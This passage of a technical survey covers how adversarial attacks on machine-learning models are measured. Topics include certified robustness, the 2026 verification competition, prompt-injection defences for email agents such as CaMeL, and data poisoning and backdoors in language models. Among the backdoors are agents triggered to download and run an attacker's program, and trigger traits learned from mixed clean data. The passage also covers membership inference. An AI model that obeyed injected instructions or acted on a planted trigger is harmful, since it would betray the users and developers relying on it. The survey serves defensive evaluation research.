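The cost of an attack also needs to be weighed against what the attacker gains. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability an attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use. This resembles the scoring system that security teams use for software flaws. FAR.AI's test covers breadth and ease of use better than capability gain. It checked whether answers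 were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate or how much they would help someone cause harm.

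## Proofs that no attack within a limit succeeds

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and for which a proof, called a certificate, rules out every harmful change within a set limit. If the proofs are correct, a more skilled attacker can't lower this number, whereas every success rate and cost estimate so far depends on the attacks the evaluator tried.

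Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified networks, that a model can be hard to fool without offering any way to prove it. Conversely, a linear classifier is easy to certify, but its margins may be so small that the certificates are useless.

### Carrying a range through the network

Interval bound propagation replaces each number in a network with a range that is certain to contain it. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and two neurons that output zero whenever their sum is negative:

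h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

score = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5

The network outputs "yes" if the score is above zero. Here h₁ is 1.0 and h₂ is 0.2, so the score is 0.3. Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most ε = 0.05.

1. The first input lies between 0.55 and 0.65, and the second between 0.35 and 0.45.
2. Adding the two lowest and the two highest values puts h₁ between 0.9 and 1.1.
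3. The difference is smallest when x₁ is low and x₂ is high, so h₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.3.
4. The lowest h₁ and the highest h₂ give a score of 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1.

The score can't reach zero, so the answer is certified. The calculation takes only two passes through the network, according to *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019).

At ε = 0.1, the same steps give a lowest score of −0.1, so the proof fails, although no attack of that size works. The steps combine the lowest h₁, which needs x₁ = 0.5, with the highest h₂, which needs x₁ = 0.7, and x₁ can't have both values at once. When x₁ is at least x₂, the score equals 2x₂ − 0.5, so the attacker has to lower x₂ to 0.25, a change of 0.15, to bring the score to zero. Interval bounds certify this input only for changes below 0.075, half of what an attack needs.

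These overestimates build up from layer to layer in a deep network. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) showed that training can largely solve this. If the training loss includes the worst score in the range, training adjusts the network until the bounds are tight.

Given enough time, a complete verifier always finds either a proof or a counterexample. It tracks how neurons depend on one another and splits the problem into two cases when a neuron might be either active or zero. Thirty such neurons can produce up to 2³⁰ cases, or about a billion. The problem is NP-complete for common networks, as Brau and colleagues note, and no known method is fast on all of them.

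### Taking a vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing needs no access to the inside of the classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy, and returns the class with the most votes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move the picture without changing the winner:

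R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p is the probability that the model assigns a noisy copy to the winning class. A share p of a normal distribution lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p), measured in standard deviations from the mean. With σ = 0.25 and p = 90%, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius R is 0.32.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the picture, and altering the picture shifts the whole cloud. The winning class loses votes fastest if the boundary between classes is flat and the cloud moves straight towards it. If 90% of the cloud is on the winning side, a flat boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the centre. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the attacker has to move the picture by 1.28 × 0.25 = 0.32 to tie the vote. Any other boundary would require at least as large a change.

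This radius is measured in the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With R = 0.32, an attacker could change one of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.32, or all of them by about 1.5/255. Covering every change of up to 8/255 per number would require a radius of 1.74.

Nobody knows p exactly, so the evaluator has to use a lower limit estimated from the votes. Even if all n copies vote the same way, the limit is only α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of error. This is the same reasoning as for an attack that fails 300 times in a row. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 10,000 copies and α = 0.001, which caps the radius at 3.2σ:

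| Copies, all voting the same way | Lower limit on p | Largest radius at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 0.95 |

Going from 10,000 to 100,000 noisy copies takes ten times as much computation and raises the cap by less than a fifth. Adding more noise raises the cap faster but makes pictures harder to recognise. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) tested a version that first uses another network to clean up the noisy copies. As the noise increased, the classifier's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 88.6% to 70%, 60% and 48%.

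### How far proofs lag behind attacks

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the best models on the leaderboard described earlier keep roughly 74% accuracy under attack. The best certified accuracy in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, is 35.5%. The gap of 38 percentage points suggests that proofs miss more than half of the robustness that exists, but the two figures come from different models. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) gives both measures for the same models:

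| Training method and budget | No attack | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds, 8/255 | 48.9% | 35.4% | 35.3% |
| SABR, 8/255 | 52.0% | 35.7% | 35.3% |
| SABR, 2/255 | 79.5% | 65.8% | 62.6% |

SABR, a newer method, applies interval bounds to part of the allowed region. At 8/255, the SABR model's true robust accuracy must lie between 35.3% and 35.7%, a far more precise range than an attack alone can give. Most of the 38-point gap therefore comes from training models in ways that make proofs possible. The network with 35.5% certified accuracy classifies only 57.2% of unaltered pictures correctly.

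At smaller limits, some proofs take too long to finish. Ladner and colleagues describe a network with 66.0% certified accuracy at a limit of 2/255, for which the verifier ran out of time on another 6.6% of test pictures. A wider version had 60.3% certified accuracy, and the verifier ran out of time on another 14.3%. The first network's robust accuracy is therefore between 66.0% and 72.6%, and the wider one's is between 60.3% and 74.6%. The wider network could be the more robust of the two, despite its lower certified accuracy.

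Progress at 8/255 has stalled. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned old and new training methods equally thoroughly and found only modest differences between them at that limit. They also found that researchers commonly choose training settings using the test pictures. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate pictures instead, the results were worse in every case. Each proof about a test picture is still valid, but the average result is better than it would be on new pictures.

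ImageNet certificates cover much smaller changes. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained networks with up to two billion parameters whose Lipschitz constant L is known in advance. This constant limits how fast the scores can change: moving the input by a distance d moves the scores by at most L × d. In the ℓ2 norm, the certified radius is

R = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L)

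With L = 1 and a lead of 0.5, the radius is 0.35, and computing it takes one run of the network. The largest model had 57.0% accuracy without an attack and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. A version trained for a radius of 1 had 41.0% accuracy without an attack and 22.4% certified accuracy, so its true robust accuracy is between those two figures.

The leaderboard's ImageNet scores can't narrow that range, because they are measured against attacks that can change every number by up to 4/255. For a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, such changes can add up to an ℓ2 distance of about 6. Even changing every number by 1/255, the smallest possible step, gives a distance of about 1.5, which is more than the certificate covers.

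### The 2026 verification competition

The annual competition gives all tools the same networks, claims and time limits. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing if it runs out of time. In July 2026, α,β-CROWN came first among 13 tools, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples in the main track. Vibecheck came second, with 1,947 proofs, 1,161 counterexamples and no recorded wrong answers. Its developers call it "vibe-coded", meaning they had AI write it.

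The networks are small by current standards, and the largest the report describes has 138 million parameters. The image transformers, which use the same basic design as language models, have only two or three layers. The winner settled 38 of 60 difficult claims about networks trained to be certifiable.

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong. An unfinished tool gave 955 such answers, and the next two gave 94 and 58. The count includes counterexamples that a tool claimed but didn't supply, which aren't false proofs. It may also miss some false proofs, because the correct answer is usually unknown. When tools disagree, the organisers accept a counterexample if they can confirm it, so a false proof is penalised only if another tool finds a counterexample.

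On the transformer test, a tool named ACT reported proofs for all 200 claims, while the winner reported 123. The α,β-CROWN team had built the test by removing every picture that a strong attack could break, so a program that always answered "safe" would probably also have scored 100%. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other tests. Its perfect score on this one could come from a real advance or a bug, and the scoring cannot distinguish the two.

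Two other tests address this by including claims with known answers. One turns 100 logic puzzles into networks, and a tool that made no errors elsewhere gave 14 wrong answers on these. The other hides counterexamples where ordinary attacks are unlikely to find them. The winner found 45 of these counterexamples but also gave its only wrong answer on this test. Ladner and colleagues would like every tool to eventually output a proof that a separate program can check.

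### Where guarantees break

**Rounding.** Most proofs treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched for inputs that lie inside the certified radius and still change the answer. They succeeded on more than 50% of attempts against random linear classifiers, up to 23% against a linear classifier for handwritten digits, and up to 15% against a neural network. Linear classifiers have exact certificates that extend to the decision boundary, which leaves no margin for rounding error.

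Rounding also complicates the competition. Earlier rules accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the limits, so one tool could prove a claim, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to obey the limits exactly. If its output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample can't be used against another tool's proof.

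**Faults in the certifier.** *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a published program that, because of rounding, computed a Lipschitz bound of zero for a network with two tiny weights. The correct bound was about 7 × 10⁻¹². A bound of zero implies that no change to the input can alter the answer, but this network's answer flips whenever its input crosses zero.

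*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) presents a check that accounts for rounding in both the network and the certifier. The check certifies fewer inputs, but the reduction was small for every model except those for CIFAR-10.

A proof covers only the changes it describes. One CIFAR-10 network in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* had 57.2% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 72/255. When attackers could change every pixel value by up to 8/255, its accuracy was 21.0%. The certificate was still correct, because such changes can have an ℓ2 size about six times the certified radius. Neither limit covers cropping the picture or redrawing its background.

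A certificate also shows only that an answer is stable. If the classifier is confidently wrong, like a network that has learned the planted labels in the canary audit, the certificate guarantees that no attack within the limit will change the wrong answer. Certified accuracy excludes wrong answers because the test pictures have labels, but a user with a new picture has no label to check the answer against.

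These proofs can require a lot of computation. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, certifying one ImageNet picture requires running a 552-million-parameter denoiser and a 305-million-parameter classifier on 10,000 noisy copies. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying networks trained with one method, with attacks limited to 2/255. Cutting the time limit per picture from 1,000 seconds to 100 reduced the total to 208 hours without changing the comparison between networks.

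### Agents that limit what an injection can do

None of these methods carries over easily to a language model that reads email. Such models are far larger, and there is no obvious distance within which all texts mean the same thing. A more basic obstacle may be that attackers can always find text that stops a model from following rules, because of how attention works (the mechanism by which these models relate words to one another). Eric Wong presented a theoretical result to this effect at the seminar that Günnemann and colleagues report on. Designers have therefore tried to prove properties of the software around the model instead.

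The best-known example is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the plumber's latest invoice and pay it.

1. One language model sees the request but none of the emails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: find the invoice, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment.
2. A second model reads the email and extracts those two values. It has no access to tools.
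3. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against security policies, such as a rule about who may receive private data.

An injected order to forward the whole mailbox has no effect, however persuasive it is, because the program contains no forwarding step and the model that reads the email can't add one. This protection doesn't depend on detecting the attack.

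The attacker can still put a false account number in the invoice, because the program is written to take that value from the email. A policy could block payments to accounts the user hasn't approved, but someone has to write the policy, and the user has to approve each new payee. The design can't stop an email from misleading the model that summarises it, or a user from asking for something harmful. It also can't handle tasks that can't be planned in advance, such as those in AgentDyn.

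Using Python also weakens the guarantee. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that features such as exceptions, which redirect a program when an error occurs, make it hard to establish where information can flow. For example, if a program stops whenever a private balance is below $100, anyone who sees it stop learns that the balance is below $100.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) goes further by building these protections into a small programming language for agents. Every value carries a label, and every step of a program passes the labels on. Its main theorem, which a computer has checked, concerns noninterference. Roughly, for any two untrusted inputs u and u′ and any trusted output o,

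P(o | u) = P(o | u′)

By the theorem, changing the untrusted text can't change the probability of any trusted output. One version holds even if the attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs. The program that researchers proved secure also runs the agent, so there is no separate implementation that could contain mistakes. The theorem doesn't cover information that leaks through whether a program finishes, as in the bank balance example.

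Strict noninterference would also forbid paying the plumber, since the amount comes from an email. Useful agents need exceptions, and *The LLMbda Calculus* criticises earlier systems for making theirs hard to audit. With a theorem of this kind, the risk lies in the exceptions, and the list of them is short enough for a person to read. Researchers have not agreed on what security guarantee an agent should have. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* proposed machine-checked definitions as recently as November 2026.

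### Testing a system that comes with a proof

Attacks can test whether a proof and its implementation are correct. If the proven property holds, no attack within the limit can succeed, so a single success reveals a bug or a false assumption. An evaluator could, for example, attack 500 pictures inside their certified radii. One success against a Lipschitz certificate would show that the certifier is wrong. Randomised smoothing at α = 0.001 allows each certificate up to a 0.1% chance of being false, so fewer than one false certificate would be expected among the 500, and several successes would be strong evidence of a fault.

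For agents, the evaluator first has to check that the benchmark tests the same property that the proof covers. *APEX* reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded against CaMeL 26% of the time. The attacks may have caused harm that CaMeL's policies allowed, or the tested version may have had a fault. The first would require better policies and the second a repair, so the evaluator needs to trace each success to its cause before reporting a rate.

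Benchmarks also measure what the proof doesn't cover, especially how much useful work the system still does. The working group on benchmarks at the same seminar recommended developing secure designs and strong adaptive attacks together. It also noted a tension between testing a whole system and testing its parts. For a system like CaMeL, attacking the interpreter directly is the better way to find bugs, but only a test of the whole agent shows whether users approve a false account number when the agent asks.

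## Measuring poisoning and data leakage

The attacks discussed so far alter the inputs to a trained model. Attackers can also tamper with the training data, or probe the trained model to learn what the data contained. Evaluations of both kinds of attack have repeated many of the mistakes described above, and correcting those mistakes has overturned some published rankings.

### What a fair poisoning test fixes

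Some poisoning attacks aim to make the trained model misclassify one chosen input, such as a photograph of a particular car. Others install a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when an input contains a trigger (a pattern or phrase the attacker chose). The tester has to decide which inputs to target, how many training items the attacker may change, and by how much. The result also depends on whether the victim trains a network from scratch or fine-tunes an existing one (trains it further on a smaller data set).

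In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) found that published attacks on image classifiers differed in nearly all these respects. They re-created the original tests of four attacks, then ran all four under common rules. Each attack had the same randomly chosen targets, could change each pixel value by at most 8/255, and could poison 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data.

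| Attack | Poisoned pictures in original test | Success in original test | Fine-tuning, attacker knows the network | Fine-tuning, attacker doesn't | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 50 | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex Polytope | 5 | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Clean-Label Backdoor | 500 | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden Trigger Backdoor | 800 | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

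Feature Collision ranked first in the original tests, and Convex Polytope ranked first in fine-tuning with a known network. Hidden Trigger Backdoor moved from last place to first when the victim trained from scratch, but that ranking is unreliable because the percentages correspond to only two to eight successes in 300 training runs.

Changing one condition at a time showed why the original figures were so high. The first two attacks had been tested on networks trained with an unusual optimiser and without the random flips and crops that developers normally apply to training pictures. With standard training, Feature Collision's success rate fell from 92% to 51% and Convex Polytope's from 88% to 19%. Feature Collision also worked only 7% of the time if the target picture was mirrored, so it would not hide a real car from a camera reliably. Some "clean" poisoned pictures were visibly damaged,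 including one of a cat that had become unrecognisable.

Training from scratch can still be vulnerable despite the low scores. A newer attack, Witches' Brew, succeeded 26% of the time under the same rules. Another, Bullseye Polytope, succeeded 2.3% of the time on CIFAR-10 but 44% on TinyImageNet, a different set of small images, where it beat Witches' Brew.

### Counting documents instead of percentages

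Researchers have usually stated a poisoner's budget as a share of the training data. Schwarzschild's team found this inadequate because, even with the share fixed at 1%, the success of attacks varied with the size of the data set, and in no consistent direction.

For language models, the choice of unit greatly changes the estimated threat. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained the start of an ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger. They measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a working backdoor.

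Adding 250 poisoned documents to the training data raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The attack therefore needed between 100 and 250 documents at every size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's. A developer who assumed that the large model would have to be poisoned at the same percentage as the small one would expect an attacker to need about 5,400 documents, more than 20 times the number actually needed. Fine-tuning gave a similar result. When the team poisoned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests containing a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

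A count also converts more easily into effort. If each attempt to plant a document has a probability p of reaching the final training set, an attacker who wants n documents there needs about

attempts = n / p

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), by Victoria Graf and colleagues, estimates p at 0.13% for comments posted on web pages. At that rate, an attacker would need to comment on about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training data. The study gives a range of 100,000 to a million pages, which automated commenting could reach. The page estimate assumes that a comment within a longer page influences a model as much as one of Souly's purpose-built documents.

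### What the 250-document result leaves open

The backdoor triggers a simple behaviour, writing gibberish, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor survives a full training process. They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program. One trigger was a rare string planted in material the agent reads, and the other was an ordinary-looking file path containing a particular company's name.

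The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the malicious command on 92.7% of prompts with the file path and 10.5% of those with the rare string. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts worked, so the single-attempt rate behind the 92.7% figure could be anywhere from 2.9% to 92.7%. The study therefore also publishes single-attempt results.

The form of the poison mattered as much as its amount. Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose produced the 92.7%, while the same share of sample conversations showing the behaviour produced 3.2%. A poisoning budget, whether given as a number of documents or a percentage, is meaningful only for a particular kind of poison and goal.

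When the team cut the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, the success rate with the rare string fell from 20.0% to 1.4% in a single series of runs. That is ten times as many documents as in Souly's experiments, but the documents were shorter, so the amount of poisoned text was similar, at roughly 500,000 tokens compared with 420,000. The training set stayed the same size, so the number of poisoned documents and their share of the training set fell together, and it is unclear from this result which of them mattered.

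Clean data can even strengthen an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer in German and had it generate lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German, and it never answered in German. They then fine-tuned another fresh copy on the same lists plus 100,000 that the ordinary model had written for other users. This copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never in the comparison prompts that didn't.

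Their explanation is that the task and the trigger always appear together in the poisoned examples, so training can link the hidden trait to the task of listing numbers, in which case the trait doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. Clean examples show the same task without the trait, so the trigger name becomes a better predictor of the trait than the task. With 30,000 examples, the success rate was zero when none or all of them were poisoned and peaked at 58.7% when 30% were.

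A tester who tries a suspicious data set on its own could therefore conclude that it is harmless, then create a backdoor by mixing it with clean data. The effect occurs only when the clean examples closely resemble the poisoned ones. It doesn't occur in every model, since one Gemma model learned the German backdoor from 100,000 poisoned examples alone. It also appeared in a small classifier of handwritten digits, so it isn't limited to language models.

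Percentages may still suit attacks that aim to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared poisoned models with matching clean ones and found that the relative increase in perplexity on clean text was roughly

increase ≈ C · s^a

where s is the poisoned share and C and a are fitted constants. They proved that a would generally be 2 if the training objective changed smoothly with s, so that doubling the poison would quadruple the harm. The measured exponent wasn't a whole number, and it drifted with model size and training time. Each comparison used a fixed amount of training text, so the number of poisoned tokens rose in proportion to the share. The fit alone therefore can't show that the share is the better unit, though their theory does treat it as the cause.

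### Backdoor benchmarks

Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, and the clean one averaged 58.3%. On a set of ordinary command-line requests, the poisoned models never produced the malicious command. An evaluator who knows the trigger can measure an attack precisely, but a developer checking a downloaded model usually doesn't know the trigger.

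Souly's team reported three measures of a backdoor. Attack success is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the bad behaviour. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that don't produce the bad behaviour. Near-trigger accuracy is the same share for inputs containing a phrase similar to the trigger, and it shows how precisely the backdoor responds to its trigger.

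*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, describes BackdoorLLM as one of the first benchmarks for backdoors in language models. The benchmark covers poisoned data, altered weights, manipulation of a model's internal activations, and attacks on its written reasoning. Tests with the benchmark found that backdoors were feasible across many models and that larger models might be more vulnerable to some of them. Results for these attacks should not be averaged together, because the attacks require very different access. Someone who can edit a model's weights has far more power than someone who can post a web page, and an average would not represent either attacker.

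The cost of training also limits how thorough these tests can be. Every trial of a poisoning attack needs a newly trained model, and Rando and colleagues note that one training run of a leading language model can cost millions of dollars. Schwarzschild's team could do 100 runs per test because their networks were small. Hu's team did three runs for each main setting and one for each of the lower poisoning rates.

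### Why average accuracy hides a leak

Membership inference is an attempt to tell whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Revealing this can be harmful in itself, for example if the training data came from patients with one disease. Membership inference is also a building block for attacks that extract whole records.

Researchers long scored these attacks by accuracy on equal numbers of members (records in the training data) and non-members. Suppose there are 10,000 of each. An attack identifies 10 members, 0.1% of them, with certainty and tosses a coin for the other 19,990 records. It gets about 9,995 of those right, so its accuracy is

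(10 + 9,995) / 20,000 = 50.025%

An attack can completely expose ten people's private information even when its overall accuracy is barely better than guessing. A useless attack could reach the same accuracy by doing very slightly better than a coin toss on everyone.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, found the opposite problem in a real attack, which was good only at recognising pictures that were not in the training set. The attack classifies a picture as in the training set if the model's loss on it is low. On a CIFAR-10 network, it was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, which it rated most likely to be in the training set.

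They proposed reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate:

true-positive rate = members flagged / all members

false-positive rate = non-members flagged / all non-members

The tester sets the threshold so that the attack flags at most, say, 0.1% of non-members, then counts how many members it flags. In the example above, the first attack flags 0.1% of members with no false positives, while the low-loss attack flags no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

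Carlini's team also built a stronger attack, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), which *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) describes as widely regarded as the best black-box attack at very low false-positive rates. It works in four steps:

1. Train many "shadow" models on random samples of similar data, some with the record in question and some without.
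2. Convert each model's confidence p in the record's correct label into a score, log(p/(1 − p)).
3. Fit one bell curve to the scores of models trained with the record and another to the rest.
4. Compute the target model's score and divide the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second.

If the curves have means of 6 and 2 and standard deviations of 1, a score of 5 is about 55 times as likely if the record was in the training data. At low false-positive rates, LiRA identified ten times as many members as earlier attacks.

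### The most exposed record

The new measure is still an average over members. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) describes a mock defence that reveals whether one named person is in the data and nothing else. In a data set of 50,000 records, no attack's true-positive rate can exceed its false-positive rate by more than 0.002 percentage points. The defence would pass, and adding more people would improve its score, even though the named person has no privacy.

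Exposure also varies widely within real data. One study used 20,000 networks, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, to measure how exposed each picture was. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the standard evaluation gave a true-positive rate of 4%, but the rate for the most exposed picture was 99.9%. The most exposed pictures included people labelled "truck" and a boat on land, which a network has to memorise to classify as labelled.

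Training 20,000 networks for every defence is impractical, so Aerni's team planted 500 canaries, each in the training data of a random half of 64 networks. (The earlier audit of evasion borrowed this idea.) On an undefended network, canary pictures with random wrong labels were nearly as exposed as the most exposed natural picture. Using the 500 most exposed natural pictures instead would have given only 63%, because exposure falls quickly after the first few.

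They then tested five defences that come without proofs. Measured leakage rose by a factor of between two and more than 50, and the ranking of the defences changed. One defence, which looked like one of the safest in the standard test, trains the released model only on synthetic pictures instead of the originals. The attack still identified 72.2% of its canaries.

The attacks and canaries had to fit each defence, as in tests of evasion. One defence, HAMP, scrambles the model's confidence values. This held LiRA to 2.1%, but an attack that used only the predicted labels nearly tripled that. Another defence, SELENA, trains its final model on predictions for each picture that come only from networks that never saw that picture. Mislabelled canaries gave 13.8%, but the figure rose to 52.7% when each canary had a duplicate that could carry the wrong label into the final model. SELENA's developers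 had considered such pairs unlikely in practice, but Aerni's team found mislabelled or ambiguous pictures with near-duplicates in CIFAR-10 itself.

All five case studies used CIFAR-10, and the measurements can err in the other direction. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, point out that testers usually draw all their shadow models' training data from one pool. The samples overlap, so the models vary less than they would with fresh data:

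observed variance ≈ true variance × (1 − sample size / pool size)

If each sample is half the pool, the variance is about half what it should be, so the two bell curves look 1.41 times as far apart relative to their width. An attack with a true AUC of 84% would appear to have an AUC of 92%. Aerni and colleagues also drew their samples from one pool, so some of their absolute figures may be too high. But the 4% and the 99.9% both came from such samples, so this bias is unlikely to explain the gap between them.

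Jälkö and colleagues found a second fault in the usual practice of applying a single threshold to all records' scores. When the overall false-positive rate is 0.1%, the rate for individual people may be much higher or lower. This variation can change which defence looks more private.

Membership is also only one kind of leak. *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) studies attacks that reconstruct faces from a recognition network. A network that had memorised randomly assigned labels resisted reconstruction, even though memorised labels make canaries easy to detect. The defences that reduced reconstruction also made networks easier to fool with small changes to the input. For each percentage point reduction in reconstruction, robust accuracy fell by between 0.31 and 5.4 points, depending on the size of the input change. A privacy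 evaluation that ignores evasion would miss this loss of robustness.

### Differential privacy and audits

Differential privacy replaces the search for the most exposed record with a proof that covers every record. Let M be a randomised training procedure, and let D and D′ be any two data sets that differ by one record. For every set S of possible outcomes, the procedure must satisfy

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

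Here ε is the privacy parameter, which is unrelated to the perturbation budget, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. Anything an attacker might observe is then almost as likely without the record as with it. If S contains the outcomes that lead the attacker to guess "member", the definition becomes a limit on membership inference:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

At a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a negligible δ, the true-positive rate can't exceed 0.27% if ε = 1, or 5.5% if ε = 4. At ε = 8 the formula gives 298%, so it provides no useful limit.

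The usual method, DP-SGD, limits how much each example can influence a training step and adds random noise. Strong guarantees need a lot of noise, which makes the model less accurate. Aerni's team tuned DP-SGD to keep 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which pushed the proved ε above 100 million, far too high for the guarantee to mean anything. Yet its measured leakage was at least 5.5 times lower than that of the other defences with similar accuracy. Most developers of those defences had compared them only with much less accurate versions of DP-SGD.

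An audit uses the same inequality in reverse. The tester plants canaries, attacks them, and calculates the smallest ε that could allow the result:

ε ≥ ln[(true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate]

If the attack identifies 50% of canaries at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, ε must be at least ln(500), or about 6.2. If the developer had claimed ε = 1, there would be a mistake in the proof or the code. When the proof and code are correct, the true ε lies between the audit's result and the proved value, just as robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. A low audit result may only mean that the attack or the canaries were weak.

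Audits also need a lot of data. Suppose a perfect attack gives no false positives in 300 trials without the canary. By the 3/n rule, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 1%, so the audit can't establish an ε above about 4.6 even though the leak is total. The 500 canaries and 64 networks in Aerni's design provide 16,000 trials on absent canaries, enough to measure a rate of 0.1%. Other methods save computation by auditing a single training run, but Jälkö's team cites evidence that the reliability of these methods is fundamentally limited. The team also warns that real records may be more or less exposed than the canaries.

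### Membership tests that detected dates

For language models, outsiders rarely know what was in the training data, so many researchers guessed. One widely used test, WikiMIA, treated Wikipedia articles from before 2023 as members and later ones as non-members. A program could do well on this test by noticing which events an article mentions, without consulting the model at all. (Dates distorted the malware tests described earlier too.)

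A 2024 review of these tests, which shares the short title *SoK* with the audit of encrypted traffic data mentioned earlier, checked for this problem by training a simple classifier to separate supposed members from non-members. The classifier used word counts and had no access to any language model, yet it revealed strong differences between the two groups in all six data sets tested.

*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) removed the difference in dates by comparing random training and validation portions of the Pile, a public collection of text. The AUC of one well-known attack then ranged from 0.4 to 0.7 across subsets (0.5 is equivalent to guessing). The study concluded that such attacks had been detecting the period a text came from.

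These failures don't prove that language models leak little. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) offers two explanations. Individual texts may leave little trace, since models train on huge data sets and often process each text only once. Or texts inside and outside the training set may overlap so much that the distinction between them is blurred. Rando's team gives the example of a model that can describe the plot of Harry Potter from reviews and fan discussions without having trained on the book.

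*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that nobody can evaluate a membership attack, current or future, without a proper sample of non-members, because the false-positive rate would be unknown. A developer can create such a sample by randomly choosing which documents in a set to leave out before training, but an outsider testing a finished commercial model can't.
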